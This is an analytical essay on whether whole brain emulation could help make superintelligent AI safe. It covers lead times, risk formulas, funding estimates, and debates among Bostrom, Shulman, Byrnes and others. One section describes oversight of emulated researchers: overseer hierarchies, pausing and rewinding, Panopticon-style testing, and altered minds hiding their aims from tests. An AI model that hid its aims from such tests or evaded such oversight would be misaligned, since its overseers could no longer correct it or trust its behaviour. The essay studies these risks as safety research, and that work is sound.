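If $W$ is 50 and $x$ is 10%, the waiting alone takes five years, so emulated researchers could not finish within a four-year lead at any speed. At a thousand times human speed, they could finish in four years only if waiting made up at most about 8% of a 50-year project, or 2.6% of a 150-year one.

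MIRI's early programme of mathematical theory might have worked within that limit. Much of today's alignment research would not, because researchers learn by training a model and seeing what it does. The abundant thinking time Salamon describes is therefore more valuable to those who believe that safety depends on theory than to someone like Leike, who expects to make progress by testing real models. The researchers must also build the friendly AI before the lead runs out.

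It is also unclear whether a human mind could work well for thousands of years. Restarting it regularly from a saved copy might keep it fresh, but the restarted copy would remember nothing learned since the save and would have to study its predecessor's notes. Four thousand years would then amount to a hundred careers of forty years each, with part of every career spent catching up.

### Surviving two transitions

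Even if emulated researchers can make AI safe, the world first has to survive the arrival of emulations. This was Bostrom's main reason for doubting the emulation route. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his book, explains that if emulations come first, there may be a second transition when AI arrives. Bostrom expected mature AI to be the more powerful technology, so people would still have a reason to build it after emulations arrived. If AI came first, emulation would add little power that AI didn't already provide, so there might be only one dangerous transition.

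Let $r_A$ be the risk of catastrophe if AI arrives in a world without emulations. Let $r_1$ be the risk from the arrival of emulations, and $r_2$ the later risk from AI if the world survives that. Emulation first is safer when

$$r_1 + (1 - r_1)\,r_2 < r_A, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r_2 < \frac{r_A - r_1}{1 - r_1}.$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the arrival of emulations carries a 20% risk.

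| Risk from AI without emulations | Risk from AI after emulations must be below | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 30% | 12.5% | More than half |
| 50% | 37.5% | A quarter |
| 90% | 87.5% | About 3% |

For someone who puts the risk from AI at 90%, emulations need to reduce it only slightly to be worthwhile. At 30%, they would have to remove more than half of it, and at 10%, their arrival is itself more dangerous than the AI they are supposed to make safe. Bostrom therefore thought that only people who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage AI should favor developing emulation first. Salamon reports that in an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit workshop, the vast majority of participants were less hesitant about emulation first.

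Emulations might reduce the second risk by narrowing the gap in ability between an AI and its overseers. Bostrom gave little weight to this, since AI could still be far ahead of the emulations, but he thought it would matter more if they were also smarter than ordinary people. He also thought emulations could multiply the leading group's time. In his example, emulations run at 100,000 times human speed, so a six-month lead gives them 50,000 years. That speed is extreme, a hundred times that of Hanson's typical emulation. At ten times human speed, a six-month lead would give them five years.

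The applied physicist Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, was more favourable to emulation. He thought that even if emulation came first, the later shift to AI built from scratch would probably be a much bigger risk than the arrival of emulations. He argued that none of the world's seven billion human minds had managed to take it over, so the first emulation probably wouldn't either. But an emulation could make a million copies of itself, which no human can do, and this ability is what makes Shulman's scenarios alarming.

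Eth's better argument is that emulations could afterwards help teach human values to an AI. Some methods of doing this depend on people judging the AI's behaviour, and people can make only so many judgements in a day. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed could do in one week what would take a person nearly twenty years. Eth also argued that if a highly competent team of emulations could not build a safe AI, ordinary humans would be even less likely to succeed. That is probably true if both teams have equally long to think, but it doesn't settle the comparison, because the arrival of emulations could also make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

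Bostrom also considered the possible benefit that progress after emulation might be more gradual, leaving more time to correct mistakes, but he found it unclear why this should happen. Gradual progress would also give rivals time to catch up, while the argument about thinking time depends on one group staying well ahead. An advocate of emulation therefore can't count both benefits in full.

### Damaged copies and changed minds

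A copy has human values only if the copying works. According to the memo, an upload could quite possibly be "effectively drunk or insane". Eth was less worried about minor errors, because brains withstand small disturbances and because psychologists and psychiatrists could screen emulations, but not an unfamiliar AI, for antisocial tendencies.

Medical evidence partly supports Eth. Patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak, so an imperfect copy might also reason well. But small errors in the copy's learning rules could gradually change its character after it had passed its first tests.

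Careful testing would use up some of the lead. Suppose a team wants to watch a copy through ten years of its own life before relying on it. That takes two years at five times human speed, or half of a four-year lead, but about four days at a thousand times human speed. High speed would make emulations quicker to check as well as more productive.

A perfect copy of a researcher could still change, as people do, and few people have had as much reason to change. It would live inside a computer among its own duplicates, perhaps for centuries, and might have the chance to take over the world. In an early online discussion of emulation, one participant argued that nothing would correct a drift in values, because someone whose values have shifted judges everything by the new ones, sees nothing to repair, and passes them on to the next version. Another participant replied that human values have always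 changed and that hardly anyone thinks this is bad.

That reply is not very reassuring, because people judge past changes by the values they ended up with. But some change is desirable, because friendly AI researchers have to decide what a superintelligence should want, and someone who learned nothing about ethics in four thousand years would be poorly suited to the job.

Saved copies are a partial remedy because an earlier version of a person can help judge a later one. Bostrom proposed that a project trying to make its emulations more intelligent should alter only a few at first. A panel of unaltered colleagues would study the results and approve the change for the others only if it seemed harmless. Any emulations the change had corrupted would be a small minority and would lose their part in important decisions.

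He also imagined a hierarchy in which each layer of overseers had half as many members as the layer below. The extra computing cost would be

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8} + \cdots = 1$$

times the cost of the workers, so supervision would at most double the total. Overseers could pause their subordinates, return them to an earlier state, or put them through realistic simulations to see how they reacted to temptation. Salamon and Shulman had a similar idea. They compared it to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates can't tell whether a guard is watching, and noted that a project could test the same person repeatedly from the same starting point.

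Such controls depend on reliable tests of character. Researchers can validate a test on ordinary human minds, but they would have to use it on altered ones, which might also be clever enough to hide what they wanted. Supervision would also take up computers, which would be a problem if hardware were scarce. A project with enough computers for fifty emulations could use only about half of them for research.

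The controls would also be a terrible way to treat people. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that AI development has to avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Rewinding a researcher because her opinions have changed reduces the risk of misalignment by mistreating her. Salamon and Shulman accepted that moral objections might rule such methods out. Bostrom suggested using only volunteers, giving them comfortable surroundings, and letting them withdraw at any time. He also suggested storing anyone who was stopped so that they could resume their lives once the danger had passed. A project in a close race might decide that it didn't have time for these protections.

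### Who chooses the researchers, and whom they serve

Eth expected the first emulations to be more ethical than the average person because the stakes would be obvious, there would probably be a public debate about whom to scan, and more people would want to choose someone better than themselves than someone worse. Salamon also thought that existing knowledge of psychology would help people select good candidates and design institutions for them in advance.

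Eth admitted that this might not hold in the competitive economy that Hanson describes, where markets would favour the most profitable workers. Secrecy would weaken it too, because a project that hides its work to protect its lead can't hold a public debate about whom to scan. In Shulman's most extreme scenario, a government chooses people partly for their loyalty, and loyal researchers might build an AI that was safe only for their employer.

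The 2026 memo expresses doubt that even a perfect emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI. Developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and by the time emulation is possible they will have put much more effort into designing, aligning and testing AI. A human mind, by contrast, would face circumstances no human has ever faced.

A defender of emulation can reply that engineers could read the state of every synapse in an emulation, though they might not know what it meant. A volunteer's decades of ordinary life are also evidence of her character that she didn't produce to pass a test. An AI's good behaviour is harder to interpret, because its developers trained it to behave well when tested.

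The memo's argument is strong if emulations arrive after AGI, as its author expects, and if developers have by then made that AGI trustworthy. But they would then no longer need emulated researchers to show them how. If emulation arrives first, the alternative is an AI whose safety nobody has established, and close study may only reveal that it is unsafe, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra did. An emulation of someone with a good record could then be the better choice, at least while it is unaltered and new enough to resemble the person scanned.

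### Rivals with the same technology

The American lead in atomic weapons is a less encouraging example than it first appears, because spies passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, in 1949, was a close copy. Spies could steal an emulation too. The file would be around 3.5 petabytes and take about a month to send over a 10-gigabit connection, so guards would have some chance of noticing. The methods for making an emulation would take up far less space, so their theft would be harder to notice.

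Rivals could use stolen emulations to build AI, and would have little reason to spend centuries of thinking time on safety first. The leading group may also be tempted to stop its safety research early and use the same researchers to build a superintelligence before anyone else does.

How long a lead lasts probably depends on how much hardware is available. One participant in the early discussion expected the first emulations to need so much computing power that nobody could sell their services for years, which would give governments time to take control. Another thought that if emulation came late, when spare computers were plentiful, even a small lead would be enough. A long lead doesn't help much if it lasts only because emulations are slow. For example, a group with scarce hardware might have a four-year lead but run its emulations only at human speed, so each would get four years of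 thinking. If hardware were plentiful, the group might have only six months but run them at fifty times human speed, so each would get 25 years.

A government or international authority could make the lead unnecessary by preventing others from using emulations to build AI. Emulations might support strict control of large computers for their own protection, because anyone with a private machine could hold copies of them captive. The authority would also have to stop ordinary AI research, or the emulations would still face the original deadline.

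### What the case needs

Salamon and Shulman's case requires a lead over rivals, secrecy or regulation to preserve it, and emulations fast and faithful enough to use the lead well. High speed makes the lead much easier to preserve. At a thousand times human speed, 50 to 150 years of research would take 18 to 55 days, plus any time spent waiting for experiments. A company might keep a secret for that long. At five times human speed, the same research would take 10 to 30 years, and a project using tens of thousands of chips for each emulation could hardly stay hidden. Governments would then have to agree on restrictions and enforce them for decades.

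Neither speed nor regulation can make up for poor fidelity. If an emulated researcher's learning rules are slightly wrong, a longer project gives those rules more time to change the researcher's character. The project could replace its researchers with fresh copies every few years, but the new copies would come from the same scan and run on the same faulty rules.

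## Does work towards emulation bring dangerous AI sooner?

Researchers would have to learn how the brain learns in order to correct an emulation's learning rules, and AI developers want to know that too. 80,000 Hours cites this as a reason to hesitate over emulation research, because somebody could use the same technology to develop less safe kinds of AI. The worry is nearly as old as the emulation debate, and in 2026 one writer extended it into an argument against almost all research aimed at emulation.

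### Why an AI developer may need less of the brain

Schons describes emulation research as recording, mapping and modelling the brain, and a developer of brain-inspired AI could skip most of that work. If somebody discovered the rule by which the cortex, the brain's outer layer, turns experience into knowledge, a developer could apply it to a blank network, train the network on any available data, and change whatever didn't suit the hardware. Engineers similarly built aeroplanes long before anyone built a machine that could carry a person by flapping its wings.

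A brain-inspired AI would probably also need less computing power than an emulation, so it could run on earlier computers. But the brain's general principles might not be enough to build one, because human intelligence may depend on details that developers could get only from a scan or from an impractical amount of trial and error. In an early online discussion, one participant guessed that if faithful emulation is feasible, there is about a 50% chance that brain-inspired AI is feasible in time to matter. They also thought that if friendly AI is feasible, unfriendly AI almost certainly is too. On those guesses, emulation is less likely than friendly AI to have a dangerous shortcut.

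### Yudkowsky's objection

According to another researcher's summary in that discussion, Yudkowsky agreed that faithful emulations of particular people would give humanity better odds than whatever AI would otherwise arrive, but he objected to speeding up the science behind them. He thought faster progress in neuroscience and brain imaging would probably lead first to brain-inspired AI or crude emulations, which were unlikely to be safe. It would also leave less time for safety research to grow and for people to learn which route was worth promoting.

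Crude emulations might be insane or brain-damaged, or they might resemble infants or a generic human. Much of the safety case for emulation depends on choosing people with known skills and motives, so it would not apply to crude emulations.

An invented example shows how the lost time could matter. Friendly AI is 30 years away, dangerous AI is 32 and the first emulation is 40, so friendly AI arrives two years before dangerous AI. A large neuroscience programme then brings emulation forward by six years, to 34, but also gives AI developers enough ideas to bring dangerous AI forward by three, to 29. Emulation now arrives five years after dangerous AI instead of eight, which is still too late, and friendly AI arrives a year after dangerous AI. To get emulation in first, the programme would have had to bring it forward by more than 11 years.

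Some people hoped to avoid the problem by developing excellent brain scans before anyone could model neurons well. The first teams able to run a brain would then have little reason to settle for a crude copy. The researcher who had summarised Yudkowsky's view agreed that scanning was the most attractive part to speed up, but thought faithful emulation was unlikely to come first unless developers were remarkably willing to hold back. Better scanners would help careless projects as well as careful ones. The reply was that careful projects need good scans more. That's true of rival emulation projects, but a developer of brain-inspired AI may not need a whole-brain scan. Early scanning would also make emulation arrive more suddenly, since many scanned brains could be ready to run once the modelling worked.

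### Why partial success could be worse than failure

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) argues that the danger comes from partial brain emulations, which reproduce some of what makes a brain powerful without reproducing a person. It says a true emulation, meaning a program that behaves like a human even over long periods, would be welcome and probably worth the risks. A partial emulation need not speak or think, and even a very accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count. The term also includes the knowledge and tools for making one. The paper argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems of emulation would be quite bad, and that only solving nearly all of them would be good.

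Partial emulations will come first because some parts of the brain are much harder to study than others. Some types of cell are rare, some regions are hard to reach, and some processes take days while others take milliseconds. No single breakthrough is likely to solve all these problems, so researchers will probably spend years able to reproduce only some aspects of the brain. During that time, AI developers could adopt whatever already worked, because they are good at finding uses for new methods and don't need the result to be a person.

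One reader replied that a sensible project would start with flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse would never turn into a runaway superintelligence. The author answered that someone else could take the mouse emulation, enlarge its cortex many times and train it by ordinary machine learning. Nobody knows whether an enlarged mouse cortex would be more intelligent, but enlarging artificial networks has worked very well. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so a company that could afford to run one human emulation could afford to try greatly enlarging a mouse cortex.

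The author also considers several ways to keep the dangerous results out of other people's hands. A single secret project could do all the work, but it would have to be so large and last so long that it would probably leak. Researchers could try to copy a brain without understanding it, but anyone able to copy a whole brain could also copy a useful piece of one. Researchers could also leave out the slow changes by which a brain learns. That would keep the learning rules from AI developers, but the author thinks an emulation accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as today's language models.

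The claim that progress will be gradual fits the history of the field, from the worm's wiring diagram to models of the fly brain. But AI developers have gained very little from four decades of partial results, which the author thinks is because neuroscience hasn't advanced far enough. If so, we can't tell from this history how much of the brain somebody must reproduce before the result is dangerous. Most emulation research will be harmless for a long time if the danger starts when 90% of the problems are solved, but even the early stages could do damage if 10% is enough.

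### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Since nobody can record every neuron in a human brain, researchers will have to infer much of what the neurons do. Holler and colleagues showed in 2021 that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts the finding but points out that it supplies only one electrical property and doesn't show how a neuron will change over the next few hours or days.

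A project could use machine learning to find the missing rules, by adjusting a model until it behaves correctly as a whole. Researchers have already tuned models of the fly's brain to perform a task or to match the fly's behaviour. But this method can produce any rule that gives the right results, whether or not a brain uses it. The author imagines an emulation that behaves just like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges, because its artificial learning rules respond to experience in inhuman ways. Filling gaps this way could make the emulation more capable, but could also weaken the reason for trusting it, which is that it copies a person. AI developers would also learn how to combine pieces of a brain with their own methods.

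How serious this is depends on the training data. A model trained on measurements of real neurons changing over several days might learn a close approximation to the biological rule, but training a model only to do well at a task does not push it towards that rule. Researchers lack data on slow changes, so they would be relying on task training, which is less trustworthy, for the rules that matter most to an emulation's character.

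### The author's exceptions

The author isn't a neuroscientist, formed most of these opinions recently, and hasn't looked hard for an emulation plan that avoids the problem. The author allows that AI developers may find partial emulations much harder to exploit than expected, and that an emulation of the brain's electrical activity alone, without learning, might be easy to make and useful. Some research, such as mapping connections without working out how the brain learns, may also do more good than harm, though the author believes this only "a little bit".

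Another exception applies if a company has already extracted the brain's most dangerous algorithms but hasn't finished turning them into a dangerous AI. An emulation project would then reveal little new, and it could make sense to race to complete a faithful emulation. The author names two groups that might extract these algorithms. Flourish, a company that reportedly has $500 million, employs a neuroscientist who wants to collect data that would help reveal "the core algorithm" of the brain. Astera Neuro has a similar plan and similar funding. But while these groups are still searching, the author thinks emulation research could help them find the algorithms.

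### Byrnes's defence of brain mapping

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that connectomics, the mapping of neural connections, is valuable for reducing the risk from AI. He defended this view in the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. Byrnes thinks that the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that the danger is that somebody will understand it well enough to run something similar on a computer. A connectome shows what the brain has learned so far, but not how it learned it. Scientists have also published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and mapped a cubic millimetre of it in detail, so he expects a map of the whole brain to add little to what AI developers could already find out.

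Byrnes expects a whole-brain map to be much more informative about what he calls the Steering Subsystem, the part of the brain that contains people's innate drives. It consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons that do very different jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. Laboratories now study about ten of these groups thoroughly each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take about 300 years, but the map could show which to study first. Byrnes hopes to learn from these groups how humans come to care about one another, which might help people build an AI that cares about people. AI developers mostly ignore the question because they can build a powerful AI without answering it.

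Byrnes also doubts that anyone could emulate a brain without understanding it. Even the fastest computers can't simulate the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time if they have to simulate each transistor, though a programmer who knows the rules can easily reproduce the game. This makes blind copying look less dangerous, but it also weakens the case for emulation. If a team must understand the brain's learning algorithm before it can run a brain efficiently, it will have the knowledge that AI developers want before it has an emulation.

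Byrnes and the author partly agree. Byrnes accepts that a project aiming at true human emulation would probably be harmful, although he would want to know the details first. The author doubts that a map alone would produce an emulation and isn't sure whether it would help AI developers. They differ mainly over how much risk is worth taking for progress on alignment. Byrnes would accept a small chance of speeding up AI for a good chance of learning something important, because he doesn't think anyone can delay AI forever. The author thinks that safety researchers have taken this kind of risk before with bad results, and that funders can't reliably tell which risks are worth taking. The author helped write a mathematical paper on logical induction and now thinks that even that paper probably should have stayed unpublished.

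Byrnes's defence applies only to mapping the brain's wiring diagram. An emulation that could do research would also need the brain's learning rules, and finding those rules is the step most likely to help somebody build a dangerous AI.

### The estimate of one day

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts a number on the effect. If somebody spends $100 million on emulation before AGI exists, the memo's central estimate is that AGI will arrive about a day sooner. The calculation multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the spending's share of a year of relevant neuroscience:

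$$\text{days gained} = 365 \times \text{share of AI progress} \times \frac{\$100\text{ million}}{\text{yearly neuroscience spending}}.$$

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of yearly neuroscience spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| How much sooner AGI arrives | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The 3% comes partly from a list of 20 major advances in machine learning. The memo classes two as strongly influenced by neuroscience: the idea of a neural network, from 1958, and the convolutional networks of 1989, which recognise images. It finds a weak connection for five others, including the attention mechanism that language models use, and no meaningful connection for the remaining thirteen, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Spending also suggests that neuroscience contributes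 little. The world spends $100 billion to $200 billion a year on AI research and development, and perhaps $2 billion to $4 billion on neuroscience related to computation. If neuroscience contributed much more than its roughly 2% share of the money, AI companies would be making an enormous mistake by not funding more of it.

The 10% allows for a rare but large discovery. Suppose there is a 20% chance each decade that AI stalls and neuroscience supplies the missing idea five years earlier than anything else would have. On average, neuroscience then brings AI forward by one year per decade.

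These figures are rough even by the memo's standards, since an AI model mostly wrote the appendix containing them. The memo gives annual spending on the relevant neuroscience as $0.5 billion in one place, $1 billion to $2 billion in another, and $2 billion to $4 billion in a third. With the central figure of 3%, the answer ranges from about a quarter of a day to about two days, which is still very little.

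More importantly, the formula assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI exactly as much as the average dollar spent on computational neuroscience. By the same formula, Flourish's $500 million would bring AI forward by only about four days, even though the company is looking for the algorithm that people worry about. If money spent on research into learning rules is ten times as likely as average to produce something useful for AI, $100 million would bring AGI forward by about a week.

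The speed-up is also an average over unequal outcomes. Four days could mean a 1 in 500 chance of bringing AI forward by five years and no effect the rest of the time. And $100 million is a small part of the total cost of human emulation, which Schons expected to be tens of billions of dollars. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $30 billion would bring AI forward by about eight months on the central estimate and three years on the high one.

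This is why the memo's estimate of one day doesn't refute *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. The estimate is the average effect of a modest sum, which would probably produce no dangerous partial emulation. The paper's argument is about a project that gets most of the way to emulating a human brain. Both could be right, because the first $100 million could be nearly harmless even if a programme large enough to succeed would do significant harm.

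### How much of the worry survives

Yudkowsky's objection made most sense when brain-inspired AI was a leading candidate to arrive first. Developers built the leading AI systems of 2026 by training large transformers on human-produced material, using methods they did not learn from brain scans or recordings.

If these systems lead to superintelligence within a few years, emulation research will hardly affect the date, because even Schons's schedule puts the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s. A commenter on the 2026 argument similarly said that AI companies have no trouble improving their models without neuroscience. The commenter therefore thought the worry was mostly moot, since governments would either ban AI research or let the companies build superintelligence anyway.

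The author's reply is strong in the case of a ban. Emulation is supposed to help because a human mind has some ability that AI still lacks. A successful project will put that ability into a computer, and will probably do so in part before it can emulate a whole person. If governments had stopped ordinary AI development, emulation work could become the easiest remaining way to make a dangerous AI.

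Such an AI might also be hard to detect. The memo's lowest figure for the brain's useful work is $10^{15}$ calculations per second, which might take only one to fifteen H100s, depending on the type of arithmetic. If somebody found an algorithm that needed no more than this, inspectors who looked only for large data centres would miss the AI.

The older worry is therefore weak if AI arrives soon, but much stronger if a ban or a technical obstacle delays it for decades. Emulation is also most likely to arrive first if AI is delayed that long, so its supporters can't dismiss the worry by pointing to the success of language models.

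The risk that emulation work brings dangerous AI sooner would deserve to be taken more seriously if a company such as Flourish found a learning rule in brain data and used it to train a model with far less data or computing power than standard methods need. The same would be true if larger language models went several years without improving at tasks that people learn easily, since AI companies would then have more reason to look to neuroscience. The most direct test would be a mouse emulation that learns. If researchers enlarged its cortex and found that it could master things no mouse can, other groups would have good reason to copy it, and a faithful human emulation might still be decades away.

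## How should these estimates guide where research effort goes?

Emulation could be the safest way to reach superintelligence and still be a poor use of the next million dollars. Carl Shulman distinguished these two judgements in online discussions in 2010, and pointed out that some of the uncertainty is about facts nobody can change, such as how hard it is to find an algorithm for intelligence. Suppose a forecaster gives emulation a one in three chance of coming first because she suspects that AI will stall. Funding emulation may hardly change that chance, because it depends on how difficult AI is.

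A short formula keeps the parts separate. Let $\Delta p$ be the amount by which some extra work raises the chance that a route arrives in time. Let $g$ be how much likelier a good outcome is if it does, and $h$ the loss from any help the work gives to dangerous AI. The value of the work is

$$V = \Delta p \times g - h.$$

Suppose that emulation arriving in time would make a good outcome 40 percentage points more likely, but that spending $100 million on emulation raises the chance that it arrives in time by only 0.1 points. The spending then makes a good outcome 0.04 points more likely. If it also speeds up dangerous AI enough to make a good outcome 0.05 points less likely, it does net harm, even though having emulation first would be very valuable.

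The gain $g$ could be negative. 80,000 Hours points out that emulated people would neither age nor die, so their values could persist for a very long time, which in the worst cases could mean permanent totalitarian rule. Friendly AI research also has an $h$. When Wei Dai argued in 2011 that the problem might be too hard for unaided humans, one participant suggested that researchers stick to topics that wouldn't help anybody build an unfriendly AI. That would include the philosophy of ethics but exclude methods for reasoning under mathematical uncertainty.

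### If dangerous AI took twice as long

In the earlier invented race, dangerous AI had an average wait of 10 years and usually won. Now suppose its average wait is 20 years, either because governments slow it down or because it turns out to be harder. Friendly AI still has an average wait of 100 years. Emulation is still impossible for 20 years and takes another 20 on average after that. The chance that neither kind of AI has arrived by year 20 is

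$$e^{-(0.05 + 0.01) \times 20} = e^{-1.2} \approx 30\%,$$

compared with 11% before. From then on emulation is as likely to arrive in any year as dangerous AI, and it comes first in 5 out of 11 of the remaining cases, or 14% of all cases.

| Comes first | Average wait for dangerous AI of 10 years | Average wait of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI | 88% | 72% |
| Friendly AI | 9% | 14% |
| Emulation | 3.5% | 14% |

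The AI slowdown quadruples emulation's chance of coming first, to 14%, and raises friendly AI's chance by a little over half. Emulation gains more because it can't win until year 20, and the race is usually over by then. To reach 14% without slowing AI, neuroscientists would have to make emulation possible after seven and a half years instead of 20. People who want emulation to come first therefore have good reason to campaign for slower AI as well.

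Funders also need to know what smaller changes achieve. The next table uses the same race to show how many percentage points each of three such changes cuts from the chance that dangerous AI comes first.

| Dangerous AI | Friendly AI a tenth likelier each year | Emulation two years sooner | Dangerous AI a tenth less likely each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 every year | 0.2 | Less than 0.01 | 0.3 |
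| Average wait of 10 years | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Average wait of 20 years | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

If dangerous AI is very close, speeding up emulation achieves almost nothing. If it is 20 years away on average, cutting two years from the wait for emulation looks better than making a tenth more progress on friendly AI. But the table counts emulation coming first as just as good as friendly AI coming first, even though the world would still have to get through the arrival of AI after emulation. If emulation coming first is worth only half as much, the gains from faster emulation in the lower two rows shrink to about 0.3 and 0.6 points, and the gains from more progress on friendly AI become about 0.8 and 1.1.

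The harm from speeding up dangerous AI matters just as much. Work that brings emulation two years closer yields no net gain in the ten-year race if it also shortens the average wait for dangerous AI by half a year, or in the twenty-year race if it shortens that wait by a full year.

All these inputs are invented, and the table doesn't show how hard each change would be to make. Slowing AI helps most in every row, but cutting the yearly chance of dangerous AI by a tenth means holding back some of the richest companies in the world, whereas making a tenth more progress on friendly AI might only require hiring people.

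The calculation also leaves out what people lose while they wait. According to *The standard case for delaying AI*, people who argue for delay usually accept that postponing medical advances would shorten the lives of people now alive, but consider this negligible compared with the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If AI could have prevented all those deaths, someone who cares only about people alive today would accept a year's delay only if it cut the risk of extinction by roughly 0.75 percentage points or more. Someone who also cares about all future generations would accept it for a far smaller reduction.

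### Three chances in a million

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* makes the most detailed attempt to put a value on emulation funding. It identifies only one scenario in which emulations might matter, where AGI exists but governments have stopped anyone from developing it further. Emulations would have to be ready before this moratorium collapses, so money spent today is valuable to the extent that it makes them ready sooner.

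The author estimates how much of the work done before AGI would still be useful afterwards, and what share of it an extra $100 million would pay for.

| AGI arrives in | Others' spending on emulation by then | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by an extra $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | $250 million | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | 2 | 0.3 |
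| 20 years | $3 billion | 3 | 0.1 |

The last column hardly changes because a longer wait gives the field more time to produce something useful but also makes the extra $100 million a smaller share of the total.

To see what 0.3 months is worth, suppose the moratorium has a constant chance $h_m$ of collapsing in any month. Emulations take $T$ months to build with the extra money and $T + \Delta$ months without it. The money makes a difference only if the moratorium survives to month $T$ and then collapses within the next $\Delta$ months. The chance of that is

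$$e^{-h_m T} - e^{-h_m (T + \Delta)} \approx h_m\,\Delta\,e^{-h_m T}.$$

A very stable moratorium makes this small because the emulations would have been ready in time anyway. A very fragile one also makes it small, because it collapses before they are ready in either case. To find the peak, set the derivative with respect to $h_m$ to zero:

$$\Delta\,e^{-h_m T}(1 - h_m T) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h_m = \frac{1}{T}.$$

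The money therefore does most good when the moratorium's expected length equals the time needed to build an emulation. Putting $1/T$ back into the formula gives $\Delta/(eT)$. With $\Delta = 0.3$ and $T = 12$, that is

$$\frac{0.3}{12e} \approx 0.9\%.$$

The author cuts this to 0.3%, since the real moratorium is unlikely to have the ideal length. Then come three more guesses. There is a 10% chance that emulations are useful at all, and a 10% chance, if they are, that the world can agree on a moratorium. In that case, having emulations before it collapses cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplied together, they give

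$$0.003 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 3 \times 10^{-6}.$$

So $100 million would reduce the risk of catastrophe by three chances in a million. The author thinks investing $10 million might be worthwhile, because the first few projects save the most time per dollar, but that $1 billion would clearly be too much.

### Would early money really save so little?

The estimate depends heavily on the figure of 0.3 months, which the author chose mainly because functionalization needs something close to AGI and can't usefully start beforehand. The field is also too small to absorb a large sum quickly. The author expects practically no benefit if AGI is less than five years away, and expects AI to redo most of the thinking people do before it arrives.

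The claim about functionalization seems to me inconsistent with the memo's own appendix. The $100 million programme of a million measurements would need only 60 microscopes and five automated systems for growing cells, running for about a year, and laboratories already know how to carry out each step. AGI might be needed to choose the right experiments and to turn the results into rules, but the cells will take just as long to mature with or without it. Even a very fast AI would therefore lack these measurements unless somebody had made them years earlier.

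If $100 million paid for a batch of experiments in advance and cut the build from 12 months to 9, the best-case gain would rise from 0.9% to about 10.5%. With the memo's other guesses unchanged, the money would be worth more than ten times the memo's estimate. The money might also save no time, because a million measurements may be too few or technicians may measure the wrong proteins. If there is a one in five chance of saving three months and the memo is otherwise right, the money is worth about three times the memo's estimate.

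The 12-month estimate is also open to question, because it depends on AGI doing the thinking. If governments stopped AI development today, an emulation might take 30 years. In the formula, only the ratio of $\Delta$ to $T$ matters, and the best-case gain is about 37% of the proportion by which the money shortens the work. Saving 0.3 months out of 12 shortens it by 2.5%, the same proportion as nine months out of 30 years. Saving nine months seems quite achievable for $100 million, when the whole field spends perhaps a few tens of millions a year and Schons hopes to emulate a small animal for about that much. Early funding therefore looks better if the halt comes before AGI, although a halt of decades is much less likely than a halt of one year.

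The three 10% guesses matter as much as the number of months. Tripling all three multiplies the result by 27, and nobody has strong evidence against the higher figures.

Emulation looks much worse when its benefit is compared with the harm from bringing AGI forward. The memo's central estimate is that $100 million of emulation work would bring AGI forward by about a day, which it treats as negligible. In the invented ten-year race, shortening the average wait for dangerous AI by a year raises the chance that it comes first by about 1.6 percentage points. Shortening the wait by 0.8 days therefore raises that chance by about 36 in a million, twelve times the benefit of three in a million. Even if dangerous AI ended in catastrophe only one time in ten, the harm would roughly equal the benefit. These figures come from two crude models with different assumptions, so they can't show that funding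 emulation is harmful. But the one-day speedup is negligible only if the benefit is much larger than three in a million.

### Planning for early AI or late AI

The right mix of work depends on when AI arrives, which nobody knows. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord described several ways that timing affects the value of work. Research done decades ahead may address the wrong danger, because the distant future is hard to predict, or produce results that somebody else would have found anyway. Ord thought that specific research done that early might easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Other work is more valuable when done early, such as choosing a better direction or acquiring skills or influence. An hour spent recruiting people early might produce a hundred hours of later work.

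At the time, surveyed experts expected human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. Ord therefore recommended spending about a decade choosing directions, building skills and attracting people before doing most of the research on particular risks. That decade is now over, so the same argument favours doing that research now.

He made an exception for work that must go through many stages in order, which has to start early. He was less sure of this than of anything else in the essay, because the business examples he knew needed a couple of years' notice at most. In Soares's toy model of alignment, some pieces take 25 years. If Soares is closer to the truth, waiting until the danger is easier to see means starting too late.

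Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave the opposite consideration a mathematical form. He compared work that would help if AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived 20 to 70 years later. He argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it, so going from 10 researchers to 20 helps about as much as going from 100 to 200. One more researcher therefore helps most if AI comes early, because less total work will have been done by then.

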